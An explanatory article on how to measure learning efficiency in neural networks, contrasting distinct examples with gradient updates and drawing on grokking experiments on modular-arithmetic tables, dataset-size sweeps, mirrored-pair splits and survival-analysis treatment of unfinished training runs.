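# How to measure learning efficiency in neural networks: samples versus gradient steps

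## Examples, updates and circuits: what is being counted

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. When people compare the learning efficiency of two networks, they usually compare either how many examples or how many adjustments each one needs before it generalises, meaning that it also gives right answers on inputs outside its training set.

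In a lot of practical work, the number of examples and the number of updates rise and fall together, because a network trained on each example only once needs more examples whenever it needs more updates. When training repeats the same small set thousands of times, the number of updates grows while the number of distinct examples stays fixed. Researchers have studied that case mostly on small arithmetic tasks, where every possible input fits in one table and the experimenter controls exactly which part of the table is used for training.

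### Examples, batches, updates, epochs

A labelled example is an input together with its correct output. The number of distinct examples, n, counts each different labelled input in the training set once, however often training uses it. Training computes a gradient from a batch of these examples. The gradient is the direction of parameter change that would raise the error on that batch fastest. An update, or gradient step, then moves the parameters a short way in roughly the opposite direction. The batch is the whole training set in full-batch training and a small part of it in mini-batch training.

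An epoch is one pass over the training set. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of 1,000 examples in batches of 50, where an epoch takes 20 updates. Batch size times number of updates gives the examples processed, with repeats counted each time, and dividing by n gives the number of passes:

epochs = batch size × updates / n

Doubling n while holding the batch size and the number of updates fixed halves the number of epochs, which makes experiments harder to interpret. This happened in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot-arm controllers that learn from recorded demonstrations. The study acknowledges that its curves mix the effect of having more demonstrations with the effect of going over each one fewer times.

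### The modular-addition table

The standard task is addition modulo a prime number, usually 97 or 113. The result of a + b mod 113 is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Both a and b run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the architecture behind language models) on 30% of these pairs and tested it on all the others. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, without its digits or any information about order, such as that 5 comes after 4. Random guessing would score under 1%. Because the test covers every remaining pair, test accuracy (called validation accuracy in many papers) is exact here, whereas on most tasks it is estimated from a sample.

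### Sample complexity

In learning theory, the number of examples needed depends on the error ε that the user will accept and the allowed probability δ that the procedure fails to reach it. This probability can't be zero because a random training set may be uninformative. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines the sample complexity m(ε, δ) as the smallest whole number such that, given at least m independent random examples, the learning algorithm returns a function with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for example, at least 95 training sets in 100 must lead to a function that is wrong on no more than 1% of inputs. The definition requires this for every distribution of inputs, whereas experiments on arithmetic tables fix one distribution, in which all pairs are equally likely.

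Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define sample complexity for a class of candidate functions, while Livni (2021) defines it for a particular algorithm in the lecture notes *The PAC Model*. Under both definitions, sample complexity is a property of a way of learning applied to a task, so a trained network, which is a single function, does not have one.

Two imaginary learners can need very different numbers of examples to learn the mod-113 table. One stores every pair it sees and answers 0 for the rest, so it must see about 12,640 of the 12,769 pairs to get its error down to 1%. The other assumes from the start that the answer has the form a + kb mod 113 and only looks for k. A single example determines k unless b is 0, which has a probability of 1 in 113, so one random example is enough at ε = δ = 0.01. Once both have seen the full table, they give identical answers, and nobody could tell from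 those answers which learner had needed fewer examples.

The storing learner also shows a small mismatch between theory and experiment. Sample complexity counts random draws, which can repeat, so collecting 12,640 different pairs takes roughly 59,000 draws. Experimenters instead set aside a fixed fraction of the table, so their n contains no repeats.

Real networks differ in the same way as the imaginary learners, though less starkly. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that on modular addition a network needs a constant fraction of the table as long as it stays in the "kernel regime", where its parameters barely move from their starting values. Networks that leave this regime can learn from a far smaller fraction. So describing a learner as "a two-layer network trained by gradient descent" isn't enough to determine its sample complexity. The description also has to specify the starting scale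 of the parameters and the length of training.

The definition doesn't limit the number of updates. Leslie Valiant's original 1984 version required the algorithm to run in reasonable time, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David separate that computational requirement from the statistical one. A theorem that covers both requirements has to give two numbers. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove such a theorem in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, for a network that must find one hidden direction in d-dimensional space. With a suitable activation function, full-batch training finds the direction exactly, using a number of examples proportional to d and a number of updates proportional to log d.

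### Logits, loss and weight decay

For each input, a network trained on the mod-113 table produces 113 numbers, called logits, one for each candidate answer. The network's answer is the candidate with the largest logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The training loss is the average of −log(probability of the correct answer) over the training examples.

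If all 113 logits are equal, this loss is log 113, about 4.73. If the correct logit leads all the others by 10, the loss is about 0.005, and if it leads by 20, the loss is about 0.0000002. Accuracy is 100% in both of the last two cases, so larger logits can keep reducing the loss long after training accuracy reaches 100%. The easiest way to get larger logits is through larger parameters.

Weight decay pushes the other way by shrinking the parameters during training. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write it as an extra term in the loss, proportional to the squared parameter norm (the sum of all squared parameters). AdamW, the optimiser that Nanda and colleagues used, shrinks the parameters directly. With their learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, each update takes 0.1% off every parameter. If the training data had no effect on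 a parameter, decay would halve it in about 700 updates. The decay per update doesn't depend on n, the size of the training set.

### Memorising and generalising circuits

A circuit is a mechanism inside a network that computes outputs from inputs. Varma and colleagues divide the circuits that do well on the training set into two kinds. A memorising circuit fits only the training examples, much like a learner that stores input-output pairs. A generalising circuit also gives correct answers on unseen inputs. Nanda and colleagues found one that uses trigonometry to do modular addition.

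Memorising and generalising circuits can both reach perfect training accuracy, so you can't tell them apart by training accuracy. A network can also contain a strong memorising circuit and a weak generalising one that both contribute to the same logits. The balance between them can shift while training accuracy stays at 100%.

### Grokking

Such a shift can come very late. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers at OpenAI on tables of this kind. Their best-known run is on division modulo 97. Dividing x by y here means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y, so 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 97. Excluding division by zero leaves 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations, and a random half of them, 4,656, formed the training set.

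Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 updates. Validation accuracy barely improved until 100,000 updates and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. Validation loss rose from about update 100 to about update 100,000, then began to fall again. Power and colleagues named this grokking, which means generalisation long after the network has fitted its training set.

The famous figure of a million updates is not typical even of the paper it comes from. Power and colleagues switched off weight decay for this run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other experiments used weight decay and a budget of 100,000 updates.

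Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, describe grokking as usually proceeding from memorisation to a plateau and then to sudden generalisation. They find no agreed explanation for it, and suspect that several mechanisms operate at different stages. Papers still use the arithmetic tables, but their conventions vary. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on 1,882 of the 9,409 additions mod 97, a fifth of the table, on the grounds that larger fractions remove the delay. Yet *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces a long delay on the same task with half the table. The training recipes differ, and the fraction of the table alone evidently doesn't determine whether a network groks.

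### One run, two counts

For example, Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30 per cent of 12,769 examples, or about 3,830. Training was full-batch, so the batch size equals n and, by the identity above, one epoch is exactly one update. The network generalised after around 10,000 epochs. By then it had processed about 38.3 million examples (3,830 × 10,000), of which only about 3,830 were distinct.

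Saying that this network "learned from 38 million examples" would be correct if repeats were counted, but very misleading, since the whole table has fewer than 13,000 entries. Training times also need a common unit, because Nanda and colleagues report 10,000 epochs while Power and colleagues report 1,000,000 updates. Power and colleagues' division run used mini-batches, by default of 512 examples, so an epoch took only about nine updates and the run lasted about 110,000 epochs.

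When training never repeats an example, the number of examples processed equals n, which removes the ambiguity. *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (2026) points out that the batch sizes in a one-pass run must add up to the number of examples, so the experimenter can't pick the number of updates independently of the data, as in multi-pass training. Because each one-pass update uses new examples, one-pass training has a higher sample complexity in the problem that Kovačević and colleagues studied. It needs on the order of d log d examples, at least at the step sizes that the known lower bound covers, whereas a number proportional to d is enough for full-batch training.

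A table of 12,769 pairs is too small for much one-pass training. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, avoided this limit by drawing the two inputs from 1 to 1,000,000 and training models to give their product modulo 67. They call the number of distinct examples the "data budget" and the number of examples processed the "training budget". They varied the data budget and kept the training budget at 600 million. The update and epoch counts below for their runs follow from their batch size of 64.

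| Run | Distinct examples (n) | Batch size | Updates | Examples processed | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition mod 113, until it generalises | 3,830 | 3,830 | 10,000 | 38.3 million | 10,000 |
| Division mod 97, until it generalises | 4,656 | 512 | about 1 million | about 512 million | about 110,000 |
| Multiplication mod 67, repeated data | 50 million | 64 | 9.4 million | 600 million | 12 |
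| Multiplication mod 67, fresh data | about 600 million | 64 | 9.4 million | 600 million | 1 |

The two multiplication runs match in every column except n and epochs. None of the 30 networks trained on fresh data got beyond chance, while 22 of the 25 that saw 50 million examples twelve times each reached at least 50% accuracy. But networks that repeated 10 million or fewer distinct examples overfitted and failed to learn the task. Although these results cover only one task and one architecture, they show that the number of examples processed doesn't by itself predict whether a network will learn.

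### Three questions for the measurer

Someone measuring learning efficiency on a task like this may want to know how much data is needed, how long training takes, or which circuit the network ends up using. The mod-113 run shows only how long training took, which was about 10,000 updates for that recipe and that n.

Nanda and colleagues chose 3,830 training examples in advance, so their experiment doesn't show how much data the task needs. The network might have learned the task from fewer. Finding out would require training many networks on different numbers of examples.

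Which circuit wins is judged at convergence, when further training no longer changes the balance between the circuits. Neither the number of examples nor the number of updates directly determines the winner. Under weight decay, the outcome depends on circuit efficiency, the size of the correct logits a circuit produces for a given parameter norm. It is easy to judge the outcome too early, because a loss can stay flat for many updates before it falls again, which Google's glossary warns can give a "false sense of convergence". An experimenter who had stopped the division run at 10,000 updates would have seen near-perfect training accuracy and validation accuracy near chance, and would have concluded that memorisation had won.

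## Measuring how many examples are needed to generalise

Researchers measure how much data a task needs by running a dataset-size sweep, in which they train new networks on training sets of different sizes and record which ones generalise. The sweep gives the data requirement at a budget, which is the smallest training-set size n at which training reaches a chosen test accuracy within a fixed number of updates. This differs from sample complexity, which does not limit the number of updates.

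### Running a dataset-size sweep

The experimenter first fixes the task, the test set and the test accuracy at which a network counts as generalising. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) sets this threshold at 90%, while *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) requires more than 95%. Whether a run succeeds can also depend on whether the experimenter uses its best or its final test accuracy. Under very strong weight decay, some of the networks in *To Grok or Not to Grok* reached 100% test accuracy and later fell back to chance, because the decay kept shrinking their parameters.

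The experimenter next chooses which dataset sizes to test. Doshi and colleagues tried 17 sizes in equal steps, from 10% to 90% of the table for addition mod 97. Equal steps work when the experimenter has a rough idea of how many examples are needed. Otherwise, multiplying the size takes fewer training runs. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) used this approach for questions that chain together k facts (with k = 2, "Where does Ann's boss live?"). At the dataset size used for k = 2, networks trained on k = 3 or k = 4 did no better than guessing. The experimenters then raised the number of questions in multiples of that size and found that the number needed grows exponentially with k.

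For arithmetic tables, it is best to report both the number of training examples n and the modulus p, because fractions of the table aren't comparable across moduli. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained small transformers on addition modulo several primes and used the ratio n/(p ln p) to predict when test accuracy would start to rise. In each new setting, the median update at which it started to rise was between 0.63 and 1.34 times the predicted one. By this ratio, 33% of the table at p = 61 is about as much data as 16% at p = 149.

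A learning rate that suits 3,000 examples may fail at 1,000, so a poor result at the smaller size may come from a bad setting rather than a shortage of data. Retuning at every size avoids this problem but multiplies the number of runs, and it needs a separate validation set so that the test pairs don't influence the choice. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan compromised in some of their experiments by resetting only the last layer's learning rate for each training fraction. An experimenter who keeps one recipe throughout should say so, because the result depends on the recipe as well as the network.

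Each size also needs several runs with different random seeds, which change the starting parameters and usually the choice of training examples. Averaging accuracy over these runs can mislead, because a mean of 67% over three runs could come from two complete successes and one failure, or from three networks that each learned part of the task. Reporting the share of successful runs at each n distinguishes these cases. In Charton and Kempe's multiplication experiments, test accuracy plateaued just above 50% and then jumped to nearly 100%, so they counted how many networks passed 50% and how many passed 99%.

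Three successful runs are still weak evidence of a high success rate. If the true rate at some n were only 37%, all three runs would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Ten successes in ten runs would rule out rates below about 74% with 95% confidence.

Finally, the experimenter sets an update budget and uses it for every dataset size. Doshi and colleagues gave each network 2,000 full-batch updates, so a network with 90% of the table processed nine times as many examples as one with 10%. If the budget is set in epochs instead and the batch size is fixed, larger datasets get more updates.

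### Data-efficiency curves on arithmetic tables

The best-known sweep on these tasks is in the 2022 grokking paper by Power and colleagues. Their data-efficiency curves plot the best validation accuracy a small transformer reached within 100,000 updates against the fraction of the table used for training. Each point is a mean over three seeds.

Power and colleagues compared training methods on the group S5, which consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network has to give the result of doing one rearrangement after another, and the full table for all pairs has 14,400 entries. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most of the other interventions. Pulling the parameters towards their starting values instead of towards zero also worked, though less well. Power and colleagues took this as a sign that small parameters suit such tasks, but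 that this explains only part of the benefit of weight decay. Some noise in training, such as mini-batches or random changes to the parameters, helped too. Every method fitted the training set within 1,000 to 10,000 updates, so training accuracy would not have revealed these differences. Doshi and colleagues later found that stronger weight decay also allowed a two-layer network without attention to generalise from a smaller fraction of the table.

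A second set of curves compares operations. Operations that give the same answer when x and y are swapped, such as x + y and x² + y², tended to need less data than similar operations that don't, such as x − y and x² + xy + y² + x. Power and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a transformer can easily learn to ignore the order of its inputs.

Subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data, although division looks harder to a person. This is because every nonzero number mod 97 is a power of one fixed number, so dividing two of them means subtracting their exponents mod 96. Since the network receives arbitrary symbols, division mod 97 is the same task as subtraction mod 96 with the symbols renamed.

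For x³ + xy² + y, the networks failed to generalise from any training set, even one containing 95% of the table. They memorised about 8,900 equations but still failed on the remaining 470 or so. Networks trained the same way did generalise on a rule that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even, so an awkward definition alone doesn't prevent generalisation.

Comparing the curves for different operations is not quite fair, because Power and colleagues tuned their training settings on modular addition and S5 and then used them for every other operation. They also found that generalisation on S5 required a learning rate within a range of about a factor of ten. The failure on x³ + xy² + y therefore shows only that the network could not learn it with these settings in 100,000 updates. It might have learned it with other settings or a longer run.

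### The answer depends on the update budget

A newer experiment shows how much the number of examples needed can depend on the training budget. Golwala trained one-layer transformers on different fractions of a modular-arithmetic table, with a default modulus of 97, and checked test accuracy every 100 updates.

| Share of the table used for training | Approximate n | First check with test accuracy above 95% |
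|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,880 | update 15,800 |
| 30% | 2,820 | update 3,800 |
| 40% | 3,760 | update 3,000 |
| 50% | 4,700 | update 3,100 |

Across the same four runs, the smallest share of examples that was enough to generalise is 40% with a budget of 3,500 updates, 30% with 10,000 and 20% with 20,000. The last figure may be too high, since Golwala tried no smaller share. A run that hasn't generalised when the budget ends gives only a lower bound on its training time, so recording it as a failure makes slow learning look like a shortage of data.

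Each share was run only once, so small differences in the table mean little. At 30% of the data, eight runs of modular multiplication with different seeds took between 4,200 and 5,900 updates. Runs with the same seed number took 5,000 updates in one of Golwala's experiments and 6,400 in another. The gap between 3,000 and 3,100 is therefore noise, although a budget of exactly 3,000 updates would make 40% of the data look sufficient and 50% look insufficient. The 15,800 updates at 20% lie far outside the spread at 30%, but a single run can't show whether that number is typical.

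The update budget also affects the measured benefit of weight decay. In another of Golwala's experiments, again with 30% of the data, cutting the weight decay to a tenth partway through training delayed generalisation from about 5,600 updates to about 16,300, on average over three seeds. A sweep with a 10,000-update budget would count the runs with unchanged weight decay as successes and the others as failures, though both learned from the same number of examples. Part of the saving in data that Power and colleagues measured could likewise come from networks generalising in fewer updates. The budget may also have affected the exponential growth that *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* reports, since most of its networks trained for 20,000 updates and the rest for 40,000.

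A data requirement is most useful when the experimenter reports it for two or three training budgets. If the requirement stops falling as the budget grows, the remaining limit is more likely to come from the data.

### Network width

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, varied both n and width, the number of values a transformer uses to represent each symbol. They trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 113 with seven widths from 32 to 64, dataset sizes from 2,000 to 4,000 in steps of 200, and 11 seeds per combination, for a total of 847 runs. Networks of width 64 reached near-perfect validation accuracy with 3,000 examples, while networks of width 32 needed 4,000.

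Average accuracy was moderate over a range of dataset sizes about 1,000 examples wide, between failure and near-perfect accuracy. A low threshold would therefore have put the requirement for width 64 well below 3,000. Huang and colleagues call their figures critical dataset sizes, a term that properly refers to the balance between circuits at convergence. They plotted the final validation accuracy at each n, which is the kind of evidence used to measure a data requirement.

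A wider network can be less accurate than a narrower one. With 2,600 examples, accuracy first rose with width, dropped to zero for widths between 24 and 40, then rose again. Huang and colleagues attribute the dip to memory capacity. A very narrow network can't store the whole training set, so it has to learn some of the rule to reduce its loss further. A slightly wider one can store every example, so it can reduce its loss without learning the rule. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, the dip disappeared and accuracy improved with width.

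### The mix of examples

When a training set contains several kinds of example, their proportions can matter more than the total number, n. Wang, Yue and colleagues (*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, 2024) trained transformers on single facts, such as "Ann's boss is Bo" and "Bo lives in Rome", and on some of the conclusions that follow from combining two facts, such as "Ann's boss lives in Rome". They tested the networks on conclusions left out of the training set.

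With 7.2 conclusions per fact, the networks fitted the training set after about 14,000 updates, but test accuracy had not exceeded 9.2% by then. Near-perfect test accuracy took about 50 times as many updates. With 18 conclusions per fact, test accuracy reached 96.7% before training accuracy had levelled off. Raising this ratio also makes the dataset larger, so Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they added people and places while holding the ratio at 9. The larger datasets showed the same pattern of generalisation as the smaller ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that whether and how a network groks depends on the distribution of the data, not the size of the dataset.

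They explain this by how much each circuit has to store. A memorising circuit has to store every fact and every conclusion, so with nine conclusions per fact it stores ten items per fact. A generalising circuit stores each fact at most twice, once for each position it can take in the chain. Adding more people and places multiplies both totals by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

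The second experiment plots training in epochs, which contain more updates when the dataset is larger. Learning curves that line up by epoch are therefore far apart by update, and with a fixed number of updates, training could fail on the larger dataset where it succeeded on the smaller one. The experiment supports the claim that dataset size doesn't change how late generalisation comes relative to memorisation, but it doesn't show that the number of updates is independent of size.

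Later papers give different thresholds for this ratio. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) gives about 3.6 for slow generalisation and up to 18 for fast, whereas *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) gives about 5.4. Since generalisation came faster at higher ratios in Wang and colleagues' runs, any such threshold probably depends on how long training lasts. Real data can fall far short of these thresholds. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a ratio of about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions built from Wikipedia. In *Grokking in the Wild*, adding links between facts raised this ratio to 6.25, and the networks then generalised to some new conclusions.

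Even a high ratio doesn't help with facts that training never combines with others. Wang and colleagues included some facts only on their own, and after 2 million updates the networks still could not chain them together. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) locates the failure in the second step of the chain. When certain facts never appeared in that step during training, the networks could use them in the first step but failed on test questions that needed them in the second. Thousands more examples of other facts would raise n without fixing this.

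Unrelated or wrong examples also affect how many examples are needed. Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition pairs with at least 3,000 subtraction pairs that had random answers, which a network can only memorise. Good accuracy on addition then appeared only in networks about 1,570 times larger than those that had learned addition alone. Wrong labels did less harm in Doshi and colleagues' experiments. They trained a two-layer network on half of the mod-97 table after randomising 35% of the labels, leaving roughly 3,050 correct examples out of 4,700. The network still came close to 100% accuracy on the test pairs while also memorising the wrong answers. A sweep on noisy data should report the share of wrong labels next to n, since networks trained on larger datasets could generalise despite more wrong labels.

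### Mirrored pairs

In a finite table of addition problems, (a, b) and (b, a) have the same answer, but a random split treats them as separate examples. If training uses a random fraction f of the table, about a fraction f of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set. Ignoring order, the training set covers about 1 − (1 − f)² of all pairs, which is more than f. When f is 30%, for example, it covers 51%.

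Suppose a learner trained on a fraction f of all pairs only stores them and treats a + b and b + a as the same. It would get about a fraction f of the test pairs right without learning to add. At f = 90%, it would score around 90%, enough to pass the threshold that Doshi and colleagues used.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured this effect in transformers at p = 61. They trained on a random 33% of the table, and about 800 of the 2,494 test pairs had their mirror in the training set. In eight of ten runs, the network got 90% of the mirrored pairs right within 520 updates. Accuracy on the other test pairs didn't reach 10% until about update 1,800. By then, overall test accuracy had been near 30% for some time, almost entirely because of the mirrored pairs.

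They then made splits that kept each pair and its mirror on the same side. With 33% of the table, one trial run failed to generalise in 15,000 updates. With 55%, the training set held around 1,040 unordered pairs, about as many as the random 33% split. Test accuracy began to rise at about the same time as it had earlier for the unmirrored pairs, but took 7,600 updates to reach 90%, compared with 5,400. So the number of unordered pairs seems to determine when the rise begins, and a requirement of "33% of the table" means little unless the paper reports how it made the split.

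An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) kept only one of each pair of mirror images in the table for addition mod 53, and test accuracy peaked at 85%. This also halved the table, so the study raised the modulus to 75 to restore the number of examples. Accuracy improved substantially but stayed below 100%.

Some networks learn the symmetry later. In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023), networks with standard training did not reliably give a + b and b + a the same answer until they grokked, even for pairs in the training set. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes learning such symmetries as a separate stage after memorisation. Researchers therefore need to measure how much the mirrored pairs inflate test accuracy in each set-up. The easiest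 way is to report accuracy separately for test pairs whose mirror is absent from the training set.

Many papers don't do this. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) uses a "disjoint-pair" split to prevent memorisation of pairs, but it shuffles all 9,409 ordered pairs and divides them in half, so about half of the test pairs have their mirror in the training set.

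Keeping mirrored pairs on the same side of the split can stop other learners from generalising. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) studied kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. When the split was symmetric, they could score 0% on the test pairs even with most of the table for training. Moving a single random pair from training to test raised this to 98% in some cases, but moving pairs together with their mirrors didn't help. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's transformers didn't have this problem, and scored about 99% or more on the test pairs in all ten runs on the 55% split.

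### A test set that shrinks

Most of these experiments test on the part of the table not used for training, so the test set shrinks as n grows. In a table of 9,409 pairs, training on 20% leaves 7,527 test pairs, while training on 95% leaves about 470. A 99% accuracy threshold allows 75 mistakes in the first case and four in the second. The test pairs also change with the training set size, so a small difference between two points on the curve may come from which pairs were left for testing.

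The experimenter can solve this by setting aside one test set before the sweep begins. They could reserve 500 pairs along with their mirrors, 1,000 entries in all, and draw every training set at random from the rest. Then no test pair has its mirror in the training set at any n, and the training set itself isn't symmetric. However, no training set can exceed 89% of the table, and test accuracy becomes an estimate, with a standard error of up to about one percentage point when the true accuracy is 95%.

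## Measuring how many updates are needed to generalise

To measure how long a network takes to generalise, the experimenter fixes the training set and the recipe, checks accuracy at intervals and records two crossing times. The training crossing time is the first measured update at which training accuracy reaches a chosen threshold, and the test crossing time is the first at which test accuracy reaches it. The gap is the test crossing time minus the training crossing time. In Power and colleagues' million-update run on a division task, the gap took up almost the whole run.

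A network with a longer gap between fitting its training set and generalising can still generalise sooner. One that fits after 500 updates and generalises after 10,000 has a gap of 9,500 updates, while one that does both at around update 20,000 has almost no gap but needs about twice as many updates to generalise. Test accuracy can also reach its threshold before training accuracy does. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on modular division and recorded the gap as zero when this happened.

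### Thresholds and measurement intervals

Recent studies mostly use a training threshold of 99%, but their test thresholds range from 90% to 99%. The choice of test threshold matters little when test accuracy jumps. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, counted 301 of 356 runs as generalising with a test threshold of 85%, and 287 with one of 99%. The choice matters more when accuracy levels off near the threshold. Some of Song and Ye's networks stayed just above 98% on the test pairs for many epochs before matching their training accuracy. A 99% threshold would have counted these networks as grokking, so Song and Ye used 98% to measure the gap.

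Training and test accuracy also need to be measured under the same conditions. Song and Ye used dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training, and they measured training accuracy with dropout on but test accuracy with it off. On random labels, training accuracy crossed the threshold 2 to 14 times sooner when it was measured with dropout off. Measuring it with dropout on therefore makes memorisation look slower than it is and shortens the measured gap between memorisation and generalisation.

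The interval between measurements limits how precisely the crossing time can be known. If accuracy is below the threshold at update 900 and above it at update 1,000, the crossing happened in between. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017), a survey of methods for predicting when events happen, defines this as interval censoring. Kataria trained one fast configuration with five seeds and got a mean test crossing time of 300 updates with a standard deviation of zero. The other means and standard deviations are consistent with measurements every 100 updates, so these five crossings could have been almost 100 updates apart. Increasing the update count by a fixed percentage between measurements, instead of a fixed number, keeps the relative error similar for fast and slow runs.

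Accuracy may first cross the threshold in only a brief spike, and measuring a noisy curve more often makes it more likely that a spike is recorded. An experimenter can instead require accuracy to stay above the threshold for, say, ten measurements in a row. This test is more reliable, but a run that crosses the threshold just before the end can't pass it. In *Predator-Prey Model*, Lopatin, Kozyrev and Pechen (2026) found that accuracy fluctuated widely near its maximum when data was scarce, and they lowered their test threshold from 99% to 95% for those experiments.

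### Seeds and unfinished runs

Crossing times vary between seeds, sometimes widely. Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each and reports a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 8% and a maximum of 18%. But the accompanying table lists 68% for one configuration, in which four of the five networks generalised, taking 350 updates on average.

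The number of seeds can also change the conclusion. Song and Ye count a network size as grokking consistently only if every seed has a positive gap, so each extra seed makes the condition harder to meet. Using five seeds instead of ten would have changed their classification of 76 of 1,736 combinations of network size and prime.

A run that ends before crossing the threshold is censored. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* describes the standard way to record such runs.

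For each run, the experimenter records the crossing time or the stopping time, whichever came first, and notes which it was. The same introduction (2024) stresses the need to define time zero precisely. The clock starts at the first update for the test crossing time but at the training crossing for the gap, so if a network memorises late, less time remains to observe its gap before the run ends.

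Suppose five runs have a cap of 100,000 updates. Three cross the test threshold after 20,000, 40,000 and 90,000 updates, and two haven't crossed it by the cap. The mean of the successful runs is 50,000, but the median of all five is 90,000. Counting the unfinished runs as 100,000 gives a mean of 70,000, which is still too low because their true times are longer. As long as more than half the runs cross, the median can be calculated without estimating times for the unfinished ones.

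The bias is worst in difficult settings, where more runs are unfinished, so averaging only the successful runs makes a real slowdown look smaller. Song and Ye excluded 1,076 unfinished runs out of 4,400 from their average memorisation times, and say the averages describe only learning within the training budget. Lopatin and colleagues report the share of successful runs next to the mean time. In one of their settings, 79% of 250 runs generalised within 300 epochs, taking 232 epochs on average. The mean alone would make this setting look faster than it is, because it leaves out the other 21% of runs.

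If runs stop at different times, the experimenter can use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Too much information* (2022) applies to logic-solving programs that the experimenters stopped early. It estimates the probability S(t) that a run has not crossed by update t:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/r) over all crossing times up to t

Here d is the number of runs that cross at a given time, and r is the number that, just before that time, are still running and have not yet crossed. A run that crashes counts towards r until it crashes. If one of the two unfinished runs in the example had crashed at update 30,000, the estimate would be 4/5 after update 20,000, 4/5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.53 after 40,000, and 0.53 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27 after 90,000.

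Researchers can relate crossing times to settings such as width by fitting an accelerated failure time model, which predicts the logarithm of the crossing time from the settings. The fit uses the probability of crossing at the observed time for each successful run, and the probability of crossing later than the cap for each censored run. This works if runs are stopped for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as reaching a fixed cap, but not if researchers stop the runs that look hopeless.

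### Crossing times on S5

Power and colleagues measured how the number of updates needed to generalise depends on the amount of data for S5, the task of combining rearrangements of five objects. They raised the training limit from 100,000 to 500,000 updates, recorded the first update at which validation accuracy reached 99%, and took the median over seven seeds.

When training used around 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the table (144 equations) raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make it five to eight times as long. Training accuracy still crossed 99% within 1,000 to 10,000 updates, and tended to do so sooner with less data, so all the extra time came between fitting the training data and generalising. Within a range of dataset sizes, having less data delayed generalisation but did not stop the networks from eventually reaching 100%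 validation accuracy.

Power and colleagues saw a similar exponential increase on every task that their networks learned. Lopatin and colleagues also found an exponential relationship on addition mod 139, using a small one-layer transformer with the same starting parameters at every dataset size.

### Kataria's scaling law

Kataria measured the effects of four settings at once, using networks with two hidden layers and no attention, and trained them on addition mod 113 and division mod 97. Three widths and four values each of training-data share, learning rate and weight decay gave 384 configurations across the two tasks, nearly all run with a single seed. Each run used full-batch AdamW for up to 150,000 updates. Training diverged in 28 runs, 297 runs reached 95% test accuracy, and the other 59 were censored because they ended without reaching it.

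A fit to the 297 successful runs gave this formula for the test crossing time:

crossing time ∝ width^−0.27 × data^−2.04 × learning rate^−0.50 × weight decay^−0.64

| Setting | Values tested | Exponent and standard error | Speed-up from doubling | Speed-up over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 128, 256, 512 | −0.27 ± 0.10 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Share of table used for training | 30%, 50%, 70%, 97% | −2.04 ± 0.12 | 4.1 times | 11 times |
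| Learning rate | 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | −0.50 ± 0.04 | 1.4 times | 5.5 times |
| Weight decay | 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 | −0.64 ± 0.05 | 1.6 times | 9 times |

Data has the steepest exponent, and Kataria concludes that it matters most. But weight decay made almost as much difference, because it was tested over a much wider range.

The formula explains 73% of the variance in the logarithm of the crossing time. Letting the settings interact and adding the task as a factor raises this to 82%. When Kataria used this larger model to predict crossing times for a setting value left out of the fit, the predictions were off by a median factor of 1.4 to 1.6.

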